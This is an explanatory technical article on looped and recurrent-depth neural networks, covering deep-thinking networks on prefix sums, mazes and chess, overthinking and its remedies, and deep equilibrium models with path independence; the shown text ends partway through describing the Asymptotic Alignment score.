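# Recurrent-depth and looped networks that solve harder problems by iterating longer

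## What it means to run the same layers again

A recurrent-depth network, or looped network, is a neural network that applies the same group of layers several times in a row, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Researchers have trained small ones on mazes, chess puzzles and sums, and large ones on ordinary text. Early examples include Neural GPUs, which learn algorithms by applying one block many times, and the Universal Transformer, which does the same with the kind of layer found in language models. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), a study of when looping is worthwhile, traces the development from these early networks to language models trained on as many as 7.7 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

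Interest in these networks comes largely from the observation that some of them, trained only on easy problems, solve harder ones when the loop runs for longer, without added parameters or retraining. This is called extrapolation to harder instances, meaning problems that need more computation than any in the training set. This makes it less clear what people mean when they say a network "has" an ability, because the parameters stay the same and only the length of the run changes.

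An ordinary feed-forward network cannot take more steps on a harder problem. It is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer transforms an array of numbers and passes the result to the next. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) points out that depth therefore caps the number of steps the network can take one after another. A 12-layer network takes 12 steps whether a maze is trivial or very hard, and a thirteenth step requires another layer, new parameters and more training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that depth and parameter count also grow together in standard transformers, the design behind most language models, and that looping allows depth to grow without adding parameters.

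### An encoder, a block and a head

A recurrent-depth network has an encoder, a recurrent block and an output head. The encoder turns the input x into a first hidden state s(0), which is simply an array of numbers. The recurrent block R then rewrites that array again and again:

s(t+1) = R(s(t), x), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

The head computes the answer from s(T). One application of R is an iteration, or loop, and T is the loop count. The training depth is the loop count, or range of counts, used in training.

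The x inside the brackets is optional. In the plain version that *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes, the input enters once, through the encoder, and after that the block works only on its own output. The transformers in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) add the encoded input back to the state before every pass, which is called input injection.

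Weight tying means using the same parameters at several depths. A network that runs one block T times needs parameters only for the encoder, one copy of the block and the head, regardless of T. Its computation includes the encoder, T passes through the block, and the head. Schwarzschild and colleagues measure this computation as effective depth, the number of layers that run. Their network for running sums has one encoder layer, a block of four layers and a head of three, so it has parameters for eight layers. Ten iterations give it an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers, and twenty give 84. They compare it with a 44-layer feed-forward network, which during training differs only in that its blocks do not share weights.

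A looped network can be compared with an unlooped network that has the same number of parameters, or with one that uses the same amount of computation. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) make both comparisons in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. On synthetic school-arithmetic problems, where guessing is right about 14% of the time, a single layer applied once reached 24.5% accuracy. A single layer looped eight times reached 73.2%, and so did a network of eight separate layers, which has eight times the parameters.

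Reusing layers saves only weight storage. The iterations have to run in order, so R loops take R times as long, as *LoopCoder-v2* notes. In a standard implementation, a language model that caches intermediate results for the words it has already read also needs R times as much cache memory, because each layer stores a separate entry on every loop.

### From A to H by hand

A graph has eight nodes, A to H. The edges A–B, B–C, C–E, E–G and G–H form a five-step route from A to H, and A–D and D–F form a dead end. The task is to decide whether H is reachable from A.

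The hidden state holds one number per node. The encoder sets A to 1 and every other node to 0. On each pass, the block sets a node to 1 if that node or any of its neighbours was 1 before the pass. The head outputs yes if the number at H is 1.

| Iterations run | Nodes holding 1 | Answer at H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | no |
| 1 | A, B, D | no |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, F | no |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | no |
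| 4 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | no |
| 5 | all eight | yes |
| 6 | all eight | yes |

Two iterations give the wrong answer, and a better rule would not fix this. After two iterations, the number at H can depend only on E, G, H and the edges between them, because everything else is more than two edges away. Deleting the edge A–B makes H unreachable but changes nothing within two edges of H, so the network has to give both graphs the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Three and four iterations fail on the same pair of graphs, because information about A can reach H only at the fifth iteration.

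This limit is well known in research on graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020) calls the distance that information has to travel the problem radius, and states that the number of layers must match it. Having too few layers is called under-reaching. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a fault of architecture, because no choice of parameters lets a network with L layers recover a dependency more than L edges away, even at infinite width. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that one family of these networks needs K message-passing layers to compute K-step shortest paths.

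The sixth iteration takes as much computation as the fifth but changes nothing, because every node already holds 1 and the hand-written rule never turns a 1 back into a 0. A trained block isn't guaranteed to keep a correct answer, and some lose it when they run too long, a failure called overthinking.

Trained networks can come close to the example. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) built a small looped transformer that lets each node attend only to itself and its neighbours, so information crosses at most one edge per iteration. It was trained on paths of one to five edges, with five to eight iterations. The network then solved queries of up to eight edges if it ran at least as many iterations as the path had edges. With one fewer iteration, accuracy fell to that of a coin toss. At ten edges the network failed however long it ran, but a wider version trained the same way succeeded.

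The assumption of one edge per iteration doesn't hold for every architecture. The looped transformer that Yang and colleagues analyse combines the graph's table of connections with itself so that each loop triples the reach, to three edges after one loop and nine after two. Two loops would span the path from A to H. In a standard transformer, every token can attend to every other from the first layer, so this particular argument sets no minimum number of iterations for it.

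### Shared weights, feedback and an adjustable count

Discussions of looping tend to conflate three separable properties: shared weights, a state fed back, and a loop count that someone can change after training. A convolutional layer shares weights by applying one filter at every position of an image, but it has no feedback. A classical recurrent network for text shares its weights and feeds its state back, but it takes one step per word, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the input and not on the difficulty of the problem.

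*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a compact version of BERT, Google's text-reading model. All 24 layers of its "large" version share the same parameters, which cut the total from 334 million to 18 million. The model went through its training data only 1.7 times as fast, because all 24 layers still had to run. Lan and colleagues also varied the depth while keeping the parameter count at 18 million. The average score was 52.9 with one layer, 71.2 with three, 81.5 with twelve and 82.1 with twenty-four, then fell to 81.8 with forty-eight.

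Each depth in the series had its own round of training, with the deeper versions starting from the weights of a shallower one. Nobody took finished 12-layer weights and ran them for 24 steps without further training. Chen bases the distinction on the fact that ALBERT applies the same number of layers to every input and has no mechanism for varying it. The shared layer could be applied a twenty-fifth time, but the model has not been trained to make the resulting state useful to the head, so the third property depends on training as well as on design.

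Sharing weights across layers can help even when the number of iterations is fixed. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022), models had to work out the values of variables that depend on one another in a chain, and were trained on the first six. ALBERT, which shares weights across layers, was nearly perfect on the next two, while BERT, which doesn't, did somewhat better than chance on one. Any comparison meant to show that extra iterations help solve harder problems has to account for this effect.

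Looped language models also differ in whether the number of loops is fixed. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro always runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn loops only a four-layer core between two opening and two closing layers, and its designers varied the number of loops during training so that the user could choose it later. At 16 loops, its effective depth is 68 layers. Chen's small network falls in between. It adds a learned vector to the state to mark the current iteration, and on the graph task the table of these vectors ends at 20, so the network can't loop more than 20 times.

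### Looping in depth and reasoning in words

A more familiar way for language models to compute for longer is chain of thought, in which they write out intermediate steps as text before answering. Saunshi and colleagues describe this as a loop too, one that produces a single token per iteration. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) defines both methods. In chain of thought, the model appends a token to the sequence and reads the longer sequence again. A looped transformer instead takes all its hidden states back as input, updating every position while the sequence stays the same length. Chen calls the first method horizontal reasoning and the second vertical reasoning.

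On the graph above, a written chain might record that B is reachable, then D, then C, while the loop marks B and D in the same iteration. Xu and Sato formalize this difference using the computation graph, a diagram of all the operations that turn an input into an output. Its size is the number of nodes, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Five iterations over the example's eight nodes, for instance, make forty updates arranged in five layers. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of thought can carry out a computation graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, while a looped transformer with a large enough hidden state needs a number of loops proportional only to its depth.

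The two methods also use memory differently, though the memory that looping needs depends on the network's job. Chen finds that adding iterations leaves peak memory flat. That network reads a complete problem and returns one verdict, so each new state can overwrite the last. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that memory grows with every loop. A model that generates text has to keep cached entries for earlier words at each loop. A model could also combine the two methods by running its block several times for each word of a written chain.

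### Where a repeated rule ends up

The successive hidden states s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on form a trajectory. The dynamics are the rule that takes each state to the next and the long-run behaviour it produces. A state with one number is enough to show the possible kinds of behaviour.

A fixed point is a state that does not change when the rule is applied. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 has a fixed point at 1. Starting from 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and starting from 5 it gives 3, 2, 1.5, so both sequences approach 1. The rule x → x + 1 has no fixed point, and after T iterations it gives the starting number plus T. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) use these two rules in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* to introduce path independence, the property of reaching the same long-run behaviour from any start. A limit cycle is a closed sequence of states that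 the loop eventually repeats. For example, the rule "−1 if x is 0 or more, otherwise +1" starts from 5 and gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. Weight tying alone does not guarantee that a network will reach a fixed point or a limit cycle. When Lan and colleagues compared the input and output of each ALBERT layer, the gap had not closed after 24 layers, and they described the states as "oscillating rather than converging".

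Unrolling means writing a loop of T iterations as an ordinary network with T copies of the block. For example, applying x → (x + 1)/2 three times unrolls into the single formula (x + 7)/8, and both turn 0 into 0.875. The loop and the unrolled network compute the same function for any fixed T, which is the basis for the argument that a longer run is only a deeper network.

### Three places where a capability could reside

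Suppose a looped network solves reachability on longer paths than it saw in training. This capability could lie in its parameters, its computation graph, or the trajectory of its hidden states. On the first view, training found a rule and the loop only applies it. Schwarzschild and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe recurrence as a pressure on training to find parameters that make progress with each reuse. On the second view, the capability comes from having enough operations in the right order. Saunshi and colleagues come close to this when they claim that many reasoning problems require depth but not necessarily many parameters. On the third view, it depends on where the hidden states go and whether they stay there. Anil and colleagues come close to this when they write that a path-independent network only has to "learn where to stop" and need not learn a whole computation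 graph.

Each answer predicts something different when an experimenter interferes with the network.

| Change | Parameters | Computation graph | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop count | The rule stays whole. Fewer loops leave the work unfinished; more loops carry the same rule further. | Each count makes a different network with its own limits. Success at 10 loops promises nothing at 20. | More loops help until the state settles, then do nothing. If the state drifts on past the answer, they do harm. |
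| Starting state | The ability remains, though a bad start may hide it. | Training fitted the layout to one start. Another is likely to give wrong answers, and nothing brings the network back. | Starts that lead to the same end keep the ability; starts that lead elsewhere lose it. |
| Weights | The ability changes or disappears, even with the same count and start. | Any weights that make each step do its job will serve, shared or not. No weights escape the limits of the layout. | Weights matter through the paths they produce. Different weights with the same paths keep the ability. |

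At low loop counts, the three answers make similar predictions. In the hand example, all three predict failure at two iterations and differ only in how they describe it: an unfinished run, a network too shallow for the task, or a state that has not yet reached the solution. Their predictions diverge beyond the training depth. The parameter answer predicts that the rule will keep working, the graph answer makes no particular prediction, and the trajectory answer's prediction depends on whether the state has stopped changing.

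Changing the starting state is a sharper test. If we delete A–B again but start all eight nodes at 1, the network marks H as reachable at every loop count, because the rule never resets a node, even though its rule and layout are unchanged. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran this kind of experiment on a trained network in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They froze a two-layer block that had learned, over six loops, to follow an eight-step walk through a graph, and trained only a small linear map that altered the state before one extra loop. The extra loop moved the answer one node further in 48.2% of cases without the map and 99.6% with it. A different map made the same frozen block advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases. On the trajectory answer, the same weights did different work because the state differed. A defender of the parameter answer can reply that both moves must already have been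 present in the frozen weights, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the maps select computations the block had learned rather than create new ones.

The rule x → ax + 1/2, where a is the only adjustable parameter, shows how a small change in weights can matter. Starting from 0, three iterations give about 1.485 when a = 0.99 and 1.5 when a = 1, so the change would make little difference to a network unrolled to three layers. With more iterations, the state settles at 50 when a = 0.99, but when a = 1 it grows by 1/2 at every step and never settles. If running the same layers again means following a trajectory, this difference in long-run behavior makes the two rules different in kind.

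## Deep-thinking networks on prefix sums, mazes and chess

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether small looped networks could solve harder problems than they had trained on. The problems were mazes, chess puzzles, and running sums over strings of bits. These networks, and later versions by other researchers, are called deep-thinking networks.

The encoder, the recurrent block and the head are all made of convolutional layers. A convolution computes each new number from the old numbers in a small neighbourhood, here three adjacent positions of a string or a 3×3 patch of an image. After every second layer of the recurrent block, a skip connection adds the input of those two layers to their output. This makes the block a residual block, a standard component of image-recognition networks. Because the network applies the same filters at every position, it accepts a string or maze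 of any size without modification and returns an output of the same size.

In the prefix-sum task, the network takes a string of bits and outputs, at each position, 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. The training set had 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and longer strings counted as harder. In the maze task, the network takes an image of a maze and marks the shortest path from start to finish. It was trained on 50,000 9×9 mazes and tested on 13×13 mazes. These sizes include the walls, so a 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid of cells.

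The chess puzzles came from Lichess, an online chess server, and each had a single best next move. The network had to mark the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. Lichess rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle and updating both ratings, so a puzzle that strong players often fail ends up with a high rating. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that. On all three tasks, an answer with even one wrong bit or square counted as wrong.

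When run for the same number of iterations as in training, the looped networks did only slightly better than feed-forward networks of the same effective depth. On 40-bit strings, they solved 25.0%, 31.0% and 35.2% with nine, ten and eleven iterations, while the feed-forward networks solved between 22% and 25%. With more iterations than in training, the looped networks solved over 90%.

Reach alone does not explain this jump. Each layer carries information one position along the string, so even the shallowest network, whose nine iterations amount to 40 layers, could connect the first and last bits of a 40-bit string, which are 39 positions apart. It still failed on three out of four strings. Adding depth with separate weights did not help much. Feed-forward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers all fitted the training strings, but the best result among them was 53% on 40 bits and 27% on 44 bits,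 and neither figure came from the deepest networks. A feed-forward network can have weights that extrapolate well, since unrolling the successful loop yields them, but in these experiments training found such weights only when the blocks had to share them.

The maze results were similar. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes when run for 20 iterations and over 70% when run for 25. The looped networks also outperformed feed-forward networks when both used filters with gaps, which cover a wider area without adding layers. At a depth of 36 layers, the looped version with these filters solved 50.5% of the mazes and the feed-forward version solved 26.5%.

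Applying the head after each iteration shows how the answer changes. On a 40-bit string, the early bits settled first and the last ones only at the final iteration, much as a person would add from left to right. On one maze, a network trained with six iterations had marked two routes leading away from the start by iteration 4 and had the correct path at iteration 7. On a chess position, the network's confidence was spread evenly over the board at first. By iteration 15 it was concentrated on several moves by one rook and a queen move that gives check, and it later narrowed to one rook move. These are single examples, and a resemblance to a known method is weak evidence that the network uses it.

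### Losing a correct answer

In the maze example, the network kept iterating after it had found the solution. Its output stayed correct for two iterations, and then a few squares flipped at iteration 9. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger decline in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They trained wider networks of the same design with 30 iterations and then ran them much longer. Accuracy peaked around iteration 40, at 94.6% on 48-bit strings and 85.6% on 13×13 mazes, and then collapsed. They called this problem overthinking. As these networks ran on, the difference between successive hidden states grew instead of shrinking.

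Two features of the original design make this likely. The network receives the problem only once, through the encoder, so any later error in the state is permanent. The training loss also depends only on the output after a fixed number of iterations, so training doesn't constrain what the block does to the state afterwards. Bansal and colleagues addressed each feature separately.

For the first, they used input injection, which they call recall. Before every iteration, the network concatenates the original input with the current state, and an extra convolutional layer merges the two back into an array of the usual shape. This increases the number of layers per iteration from four to five.

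Supplying the problem at every step matters for a loop that has to settle. The rule s → (s + 1)/2 from the previous section converges to 1 from every starting number, so if the problem enters only as the starting number, the loop erases it. The rule s → (s + x)/2 uses the problem x at every step and converges to x, so its state can settle and still depend on the problem.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a general version of this point. Under mild assumptions, and for almost all parameter settings, a smooth loop without injection has only isolated fixed points. The input can select among these points but cannot create new ones. Even the selection is hard to learn, because near an attracting fixed point the original input's influence on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations. In tests on small looped transformers,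 the versions without injection scored 0% on prefix sums in every configuration but did better on chess and Sudoku. Labovich's explanation is that the set of fixed points depends on the size of the state, which changes when the strings go from 32 to 512 bits but stays the same for a chess board. The proof covers only loops that settle, so a network stopped at the right moment could still give correct answers without a useful fixed point.

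The progressive loss remedies the fixed iteration count by changing how the training error is computed. If the maximum is 30 iterations, for example, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw two random whole numbers whose sum is at most 30, for example 12 and 7.
2. Run the block 12 times without recording the information needed to adjust the parameters.
3. Take the resulting state as a new starting point, run the block 7 more times and measure the error of the output.
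4. Separately, run the block 30 times from the encoder's state and measure that error too.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors.

Because step 3 does not begin at a fixed iteration, training does not reward the block for behaviour that works only on, say, the fifth pass. The block is also trained to improve half-finished and partly wrong states. The best weighting of the two errors differed by task. Bansal and colleagues used only the error from step 3 for prefix sums, weighted the two errors equally for chess, and gave the error from step 3 a weight of 0.01 for mazes.

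### From 32 bits to 512, and from 9×9 mazes to 801×801

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with each remedy alone, with both, and with neither. The table gives each network's accuracy at its best iteration. The chess column covers the 100,000 puzzles that directly follow the training puzzles in order of difficulty.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
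| Looped | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Looped, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Looped, injection | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Looped, injection and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

On strings and mazes, injection accounts for most of the gain. On strings, the progressive loss added little accuracy but roughly halved the number of iterations needed to reach peak accuracy, from 466 to 237. On mazes, it raised average accuracy from 83% to 97% and made the runs far more consistent. These averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training set, including one in five maze networks with injection and about half of all chess networks, so they reflect how well successfully trained networks perform more than how often training succeeds.

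The networks needed more iterations than the training limit of 30 to solve the 512-bit strings, because the last output bit depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away. With five layers per iteration, one in the encoder and three in the head, information takes at least 102 iterations to travel that far. In 30 iterations it can travel only 154 positions. The networks passed 97% after about 200 iterations, roughly twice the minimum.

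The network completely solved 74 of 100 larger mazes, each 201×201, using 2,000 iterations, or 10,004 layers. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also show one 801×801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 iterations. (A caption gives 10,000, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers fits only the higher figure.) This shows that a network can run that long and still produce a correct solution, but one maze doesn't give a success rate at this size.

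To test whether the random intermediate start matters, they repeated the prefix-sum training with the first random number always set to zero, so the loop always began from the encoder's state and only its length varied. Accuracy on 512-bit strings averaged 90.27%, compared with 97.12% for random starts. The spread between training runs was wide, about 6 percentage points for the zero-start version, and networks with injection and the ordinary loss had already reached 96.2%. The comparison suggests that varying the loop count alone is not enough, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

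Networks trained with a loss that penalised errors more heavily at later iterations did worse. They solved 72% of the 512-bit strings. They also solved 93.8% of the 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes, so success at several times the training size did not guarantee success on larger mazes.

### Interfering with a running network

Bansal and colleagues also altered the hidden state of maze solvers while the networks were running. They added random noise to it, replaced it with zeros, or swapped it for the state the network had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze. All tests used 13×13 mazes. Networks without injection never recovered from any of these changes. The table shows the average number of iterations that networks with injection needed to solve the maze, with accuracy in brackets.

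| Change to the hidden state | Injection, ordinary loss | Injection, progressive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 (100%) | 22.1 (100%) |
| Noise added | 35.7 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) |
| Replaced with zeros | 35.0 (96%) | 22.5 (100%) |
| Swapped with another maze's state | 33.9 (97%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Zeroing the state erases everything the encoder contributed and everything the loop has computed since. According to the main text, this happened after iteration 50, when the network had already solved the maze, but according to the appendix, it happened at the first iteration. The network trained with the progressive loss then needed about as many iterations to solve the maze as it did without the disturbance. It can therefore rebuild the solution from the injected input, without the encoder's starting state.

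After the swap, the state contains the finished path of maze B, while the injected input is maze A. A network without injection outputs the path for B because it has no other information. A network with injection replaces that path with the solution to A. This takes about six more iterations than starting from zeros, presumably because the block has to remove the wrong path as well as build the right one. Networks trained with the ordinary loss also recover nearly every time, although their training always began from the encoder's state. Recovery therefore depends on injection, and the progressive loss mainly speeds it up.

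In a further test, Bansal and colleagues moved the maze's finish two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations, without altering the state, and injected the edited maze from then on. Networks with injection corrected the path within a few iterations, far fewer than a new maze takes. The block could reuse the old state and only had to revise the part that no longer matched the maze.

Bansal and colleagues made the same kind of edit to strings, flipping one bit of a 48-bit input after the network had solved it. Such a flip reverses the correct output at that position and at every later one. The recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string. This would be expected if each iteration carries the correction a fixed distance to the right, and it fits the earlier observation that the first bits settle first.

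Swapping the state ruined the answer for good only in the networks without injection. It should have done so in all of them if training had merely fitted a fixed layout of operations to one starting state. The other two answers from the previous section, a rule stored in the parameters and a trajectory that leads back to the solution, predict the recoveries equally well. Bansal and colleagues favour the trajectory description. They saw the change from one state to the next shrink as their networks ran, and concluded that the networks converge to a fixed point. However, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, later found that one of these maze solvers usually ends up alternating between two states while its answer stays correct.

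### Stopping the state from growing

Even with both remedies, training small deep-thinking networks was unreliable. The string networks of Bansal and colleagues held 400 numbers at each position. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 networks of the same type with only 32 numbers per position, and just two exceeded 90% on 512-bit strings.

They traced the trouble to growth in the hidden state's values. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. In the trained networks this factor was typically above 1, so the state can grow each time the loop applies the layer. A state that grows by 10% per iteration is about 17 times its original size after 30 iterations, which is harmless, but about 190 million times after 200. A network can therefore work normally at its training depth and produce numeric overflow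 on a longer problem.

Bear and colleagues redesigned the block so that it brings states closer together. For any two states s and s′ and the same input x, it should satisfy

‖R(s, x) − R(s′, x)‖ ≤ K ‖s − s′‖, with K < 1,

where the double bars stand for length. The smallest K that works for every pair is the block's Lipschitz constant. By a classical result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, such a block has exactly one fixed point for each input and reaches it from every starting state, which makes the network path-independent by construction.

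To achieve this, they divide each filter in the loop by an estimate of its spectral norm and use only activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1. An ordinary skip connection can stretch the state by adding a layer's input to its output, so they take a weighted average of the two instead. The injected input passes through a separate layer that needs no constraint, because adding the same quantity to two states leaves the distance between them unchanged.

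Choosing K involves a trade-off. When K is 0.5, a difference of 1 between two states shrinks to about 0.001 in ten iterations, so information from one end of a long string would fade before it reached the other. When K is 0.99, about 0.90 remains. Bear and colleagues therefore keep K just below 1.

With these changes, 28 of the 30 small networks exceeded 90% on 512-bit strings, and on some tasks the new design needed about a thousandth as many parameters as the old one. The constraint may not explain all of the improvement, because the redesign also included a different activation function, and the older networks extrapolated better when Bear and colleagues changed only that function.

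A loop that is guaranteed to settle can still settle on a wrong answer. Many of the constrained networks trained on 9×9 mazes, the size Bansal and colleagues had used for training, learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the networks were instead trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33. The method was also tried on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 15 cities with random distances, the network's tours had an average length of 3.99, against 7.5 for random tours and 2.85 for the simple method of always going to the nearest unvisited city. For 30 cities the figures were 6.02, 15.0 and 3.50. The network's tours were 40% longer than the simple method's for 15 cities and 72% longer for 30, so its procedure carried over to larger problems but produced relatively worse tours.

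### Why chess gained so little

On chess, Bansal and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 78.8% for the plain looped network to 82.7% with both remedies. Each figure comes from that network's best iteration, so the difference measures the effect of the remedies rather than of more iterations. Either remedy alone raised accuracy above 82%. The main benefit of using both was to prevent the sharp drop in accuracy that the other looped networks showed after about 70 iterations. On much harder puzzles, even the best version's accuracy levelled off. Schwarzschild and colleagues had also found that additional iterations gave only modest gains on chess.

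A chess board stays the same size as puzzles get harder. Its opposite edges are seven squares apart, and a single iteration, together with the encoder and head, has enough layers to connect them. Extra iterations can therefore help only if a puzzle requires more computation on squares the network can already connect, whereas most of the extra iterations on a 512-bit string are needed to move information across the input.

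It is also unclear whether higher-rated puzzles require more computation. The rating depends on how often people fail, and they may fail because the winning line is long or because it is short but looks unnatural. Schwarzschild and colleagues assumed that higher ratings mean more computation, but acknowledged that the ratings may be a poor guide to it.

The chess networks had also not mastered the easy puzzles. On new puzzles of the same difficulty as those in training, the best version scored 94.2%, while the string and maze networks with injection scored at least 99.7% on the equivalent test. A method that still fails on some easy puzzles is a weak basis for solving harder ones, however many times the network repeats it. Bear and colleagues make a similar point about their own chess networks, which did not reach 100% even on the training puzzles. Their constrained design reached about the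 same maximum accuracy on chess as the older one, so an unstable state is unlikely to be what limited the older networks.

These results suggest that extra iterations help when a hard problem can be solved by running the procedure for easy ones longer. A longer string requires the same update at more positions, and a larger maze requires the same kind of search over more cells. A hard chess puzzle may instead depend on a pattern that was absent from the easy puzzles and that repeating the block cannot supply.

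Extra iterations can help with harder problems even when the board size is fixed. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained a looped network with 16 iterations on Sudoku, where the grid is always 9×9 but a puzzle with more blanks needs more rounds of elimination. On puzzles with more blanks than any in training, accuracy rose from 19% at 16 iterations to 34% when the network ran for longer. Viakhirev and colleagues argue that only a fixed-size test isolates the value of extra iterations. Larger mazes and longer strings also require a block that works the same way at any input size, which deep-thinking networks can do largely because of their sliding filters.

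## Equilibrium models and independence from the starting state

With a deep-thinking network, someone chooses the number of iterations and can check afterwards whether the hidden state has settled. In a deep equilibrium model, settling is part of the definition. The head reads the answer from a fixed point z*, a state that satisfies

z* = f(x, z*),

where f is the recurrent block and x is the input. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, proposed this design after observing that, in sequence models with tied weights, each further layer tended to change the state less than the one before. They decided to compute the state that the layers were approaching, instead of stopping after a set number of them.

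### Finding a fixed point and training through it

Suppose a model's state is a single number z, and each iteration replaces z with f(x, z) = wz + x, where w = 0.9 and x = 1. The fixed point is 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The first three iterations give 1, 1.9 and 2.71 from a start at 0, and 91, 82.9 and 75.61 from a start at 100. After 100 iterations, both sequences are within 0.003 of 10.

States converge because each pass multiplies the distance between any two of them by 0.9. Bear and colleagues built this contraction condition (K = 0.9) into their networks. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations a trained network needs depends on the difficulty of the input as well as the rate of contraction.

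Bai and colleagues use a faster method than repeated application. They rewrite the equation as f(x, z) − z = 0 and solve it with Broyden's method, a root-finding algorithm that uses its previous steps to estimate how the gap f(x, z) − z responds to a change in z. In the example, its first step goes from 0 to 1, just as plain iteration does. That step reduces the gap by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9, so the solver takes a second step of 9, which lands on the solution, 10. A real block is not linear, so the solver needs more steps, and it stops when the gap is small enough or it reaches a step limit.

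Training an ordinary network means working backwards through every operation in the run, which requires storing all the intermediate states. Equilibrium models avoid this through implicit differentiation, which calculates how the fixed point itself moves when a weight changes. For a state with one number,

dz*/dw = (∂f/∂w) / (1 − ∂f/∂z), evaluated at z*.

The numerator is the direct effect of the weight on the block's output. The denominator accounts for feedback, since changing the state also changes the block's next input. In the example, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 0.1, so the derivative is 100. Raising w from 0.9 to 0.901 therefore moves the fixed point from 10 to about 10.1. When the state is a vector, the division becomes a system of linear equations. The formula doesn't include the starting state or any of the solver's steps, so training memory does not grow with the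 number of steps.

Bai and colleagues compared an equilibrium transformer with a 16-layer transformer of similar size on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million words. The equilibrium model used 2.7 gigabytes of memory during training, compared with 8.5 for the 16-layer transformer. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, was nearly the same, at 24.2 and 24.3 respectively. However, equilibrium transformers took 2.82 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.76 times as long to run.

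In a comparison of smaller models, the equilibrium version outperformed a transformer with 16 weight-tied layers, with a perplexity of 32.4 against 34.9. However, *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) reports that ordinary weight-tied networks can classify small photographs more accurately than equilibrium models while using less computation.

A root-finding solver can find a fixed point that a loop would not reach even if it ran forever. The rule f(x, z) = 2z − x has a fixed point at 10 when x = 10, but iterating from 11 gives 12, 14, then 18, moving further from 10 each time. A solver can still find 10. Anil and colleagues therefore describe the fixed-point equation as more general than an infinitely deep weight-tied network. Bai and colleagues saw a milder difference in practice, when a deep stack of weight-tied layers oscillated around a fixed point that the solver reached steadily.

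*Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) states that equilibrium models "do not have a prescribed computation graph". Each run still performs a definite list of operations, but the solver determines their number and order during the run. If such a model solves hard problems, it is difficult to attribute that ability to a layout fixed in advance.

### The path independence hypothesis

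Most equilibrium models have no built-in contraction, so they may have several fixed points for a given input, or none. Anil and colleagues investigated whether trained models nevertheless reach the same long-run behaviour from any starting state, a property called path independence, and whether those that do are better at harder problems. Their path independence hypothesis predicts that, among models that fit the training data, path-independent ones will gain more accuracy from extra iterations than the others.

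Two familiar computations illustrate independence from the starting state. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function reaches the same lowest point from any start, and if the shape of the bowl makes progress slow, more steps make up for it. The result of a weather simulation, however, depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a particular day.

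To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues introduced the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Run the network on each input from its usual starting state, often all zeros, and record the end states z₁ and z₂.
2. Run it again with the end states swapped, so that x₁ starts from z₂ and x₂ starts from z₁.
3. For each input, compute the cosine similarity between its first and second end states. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
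4. Average the results.

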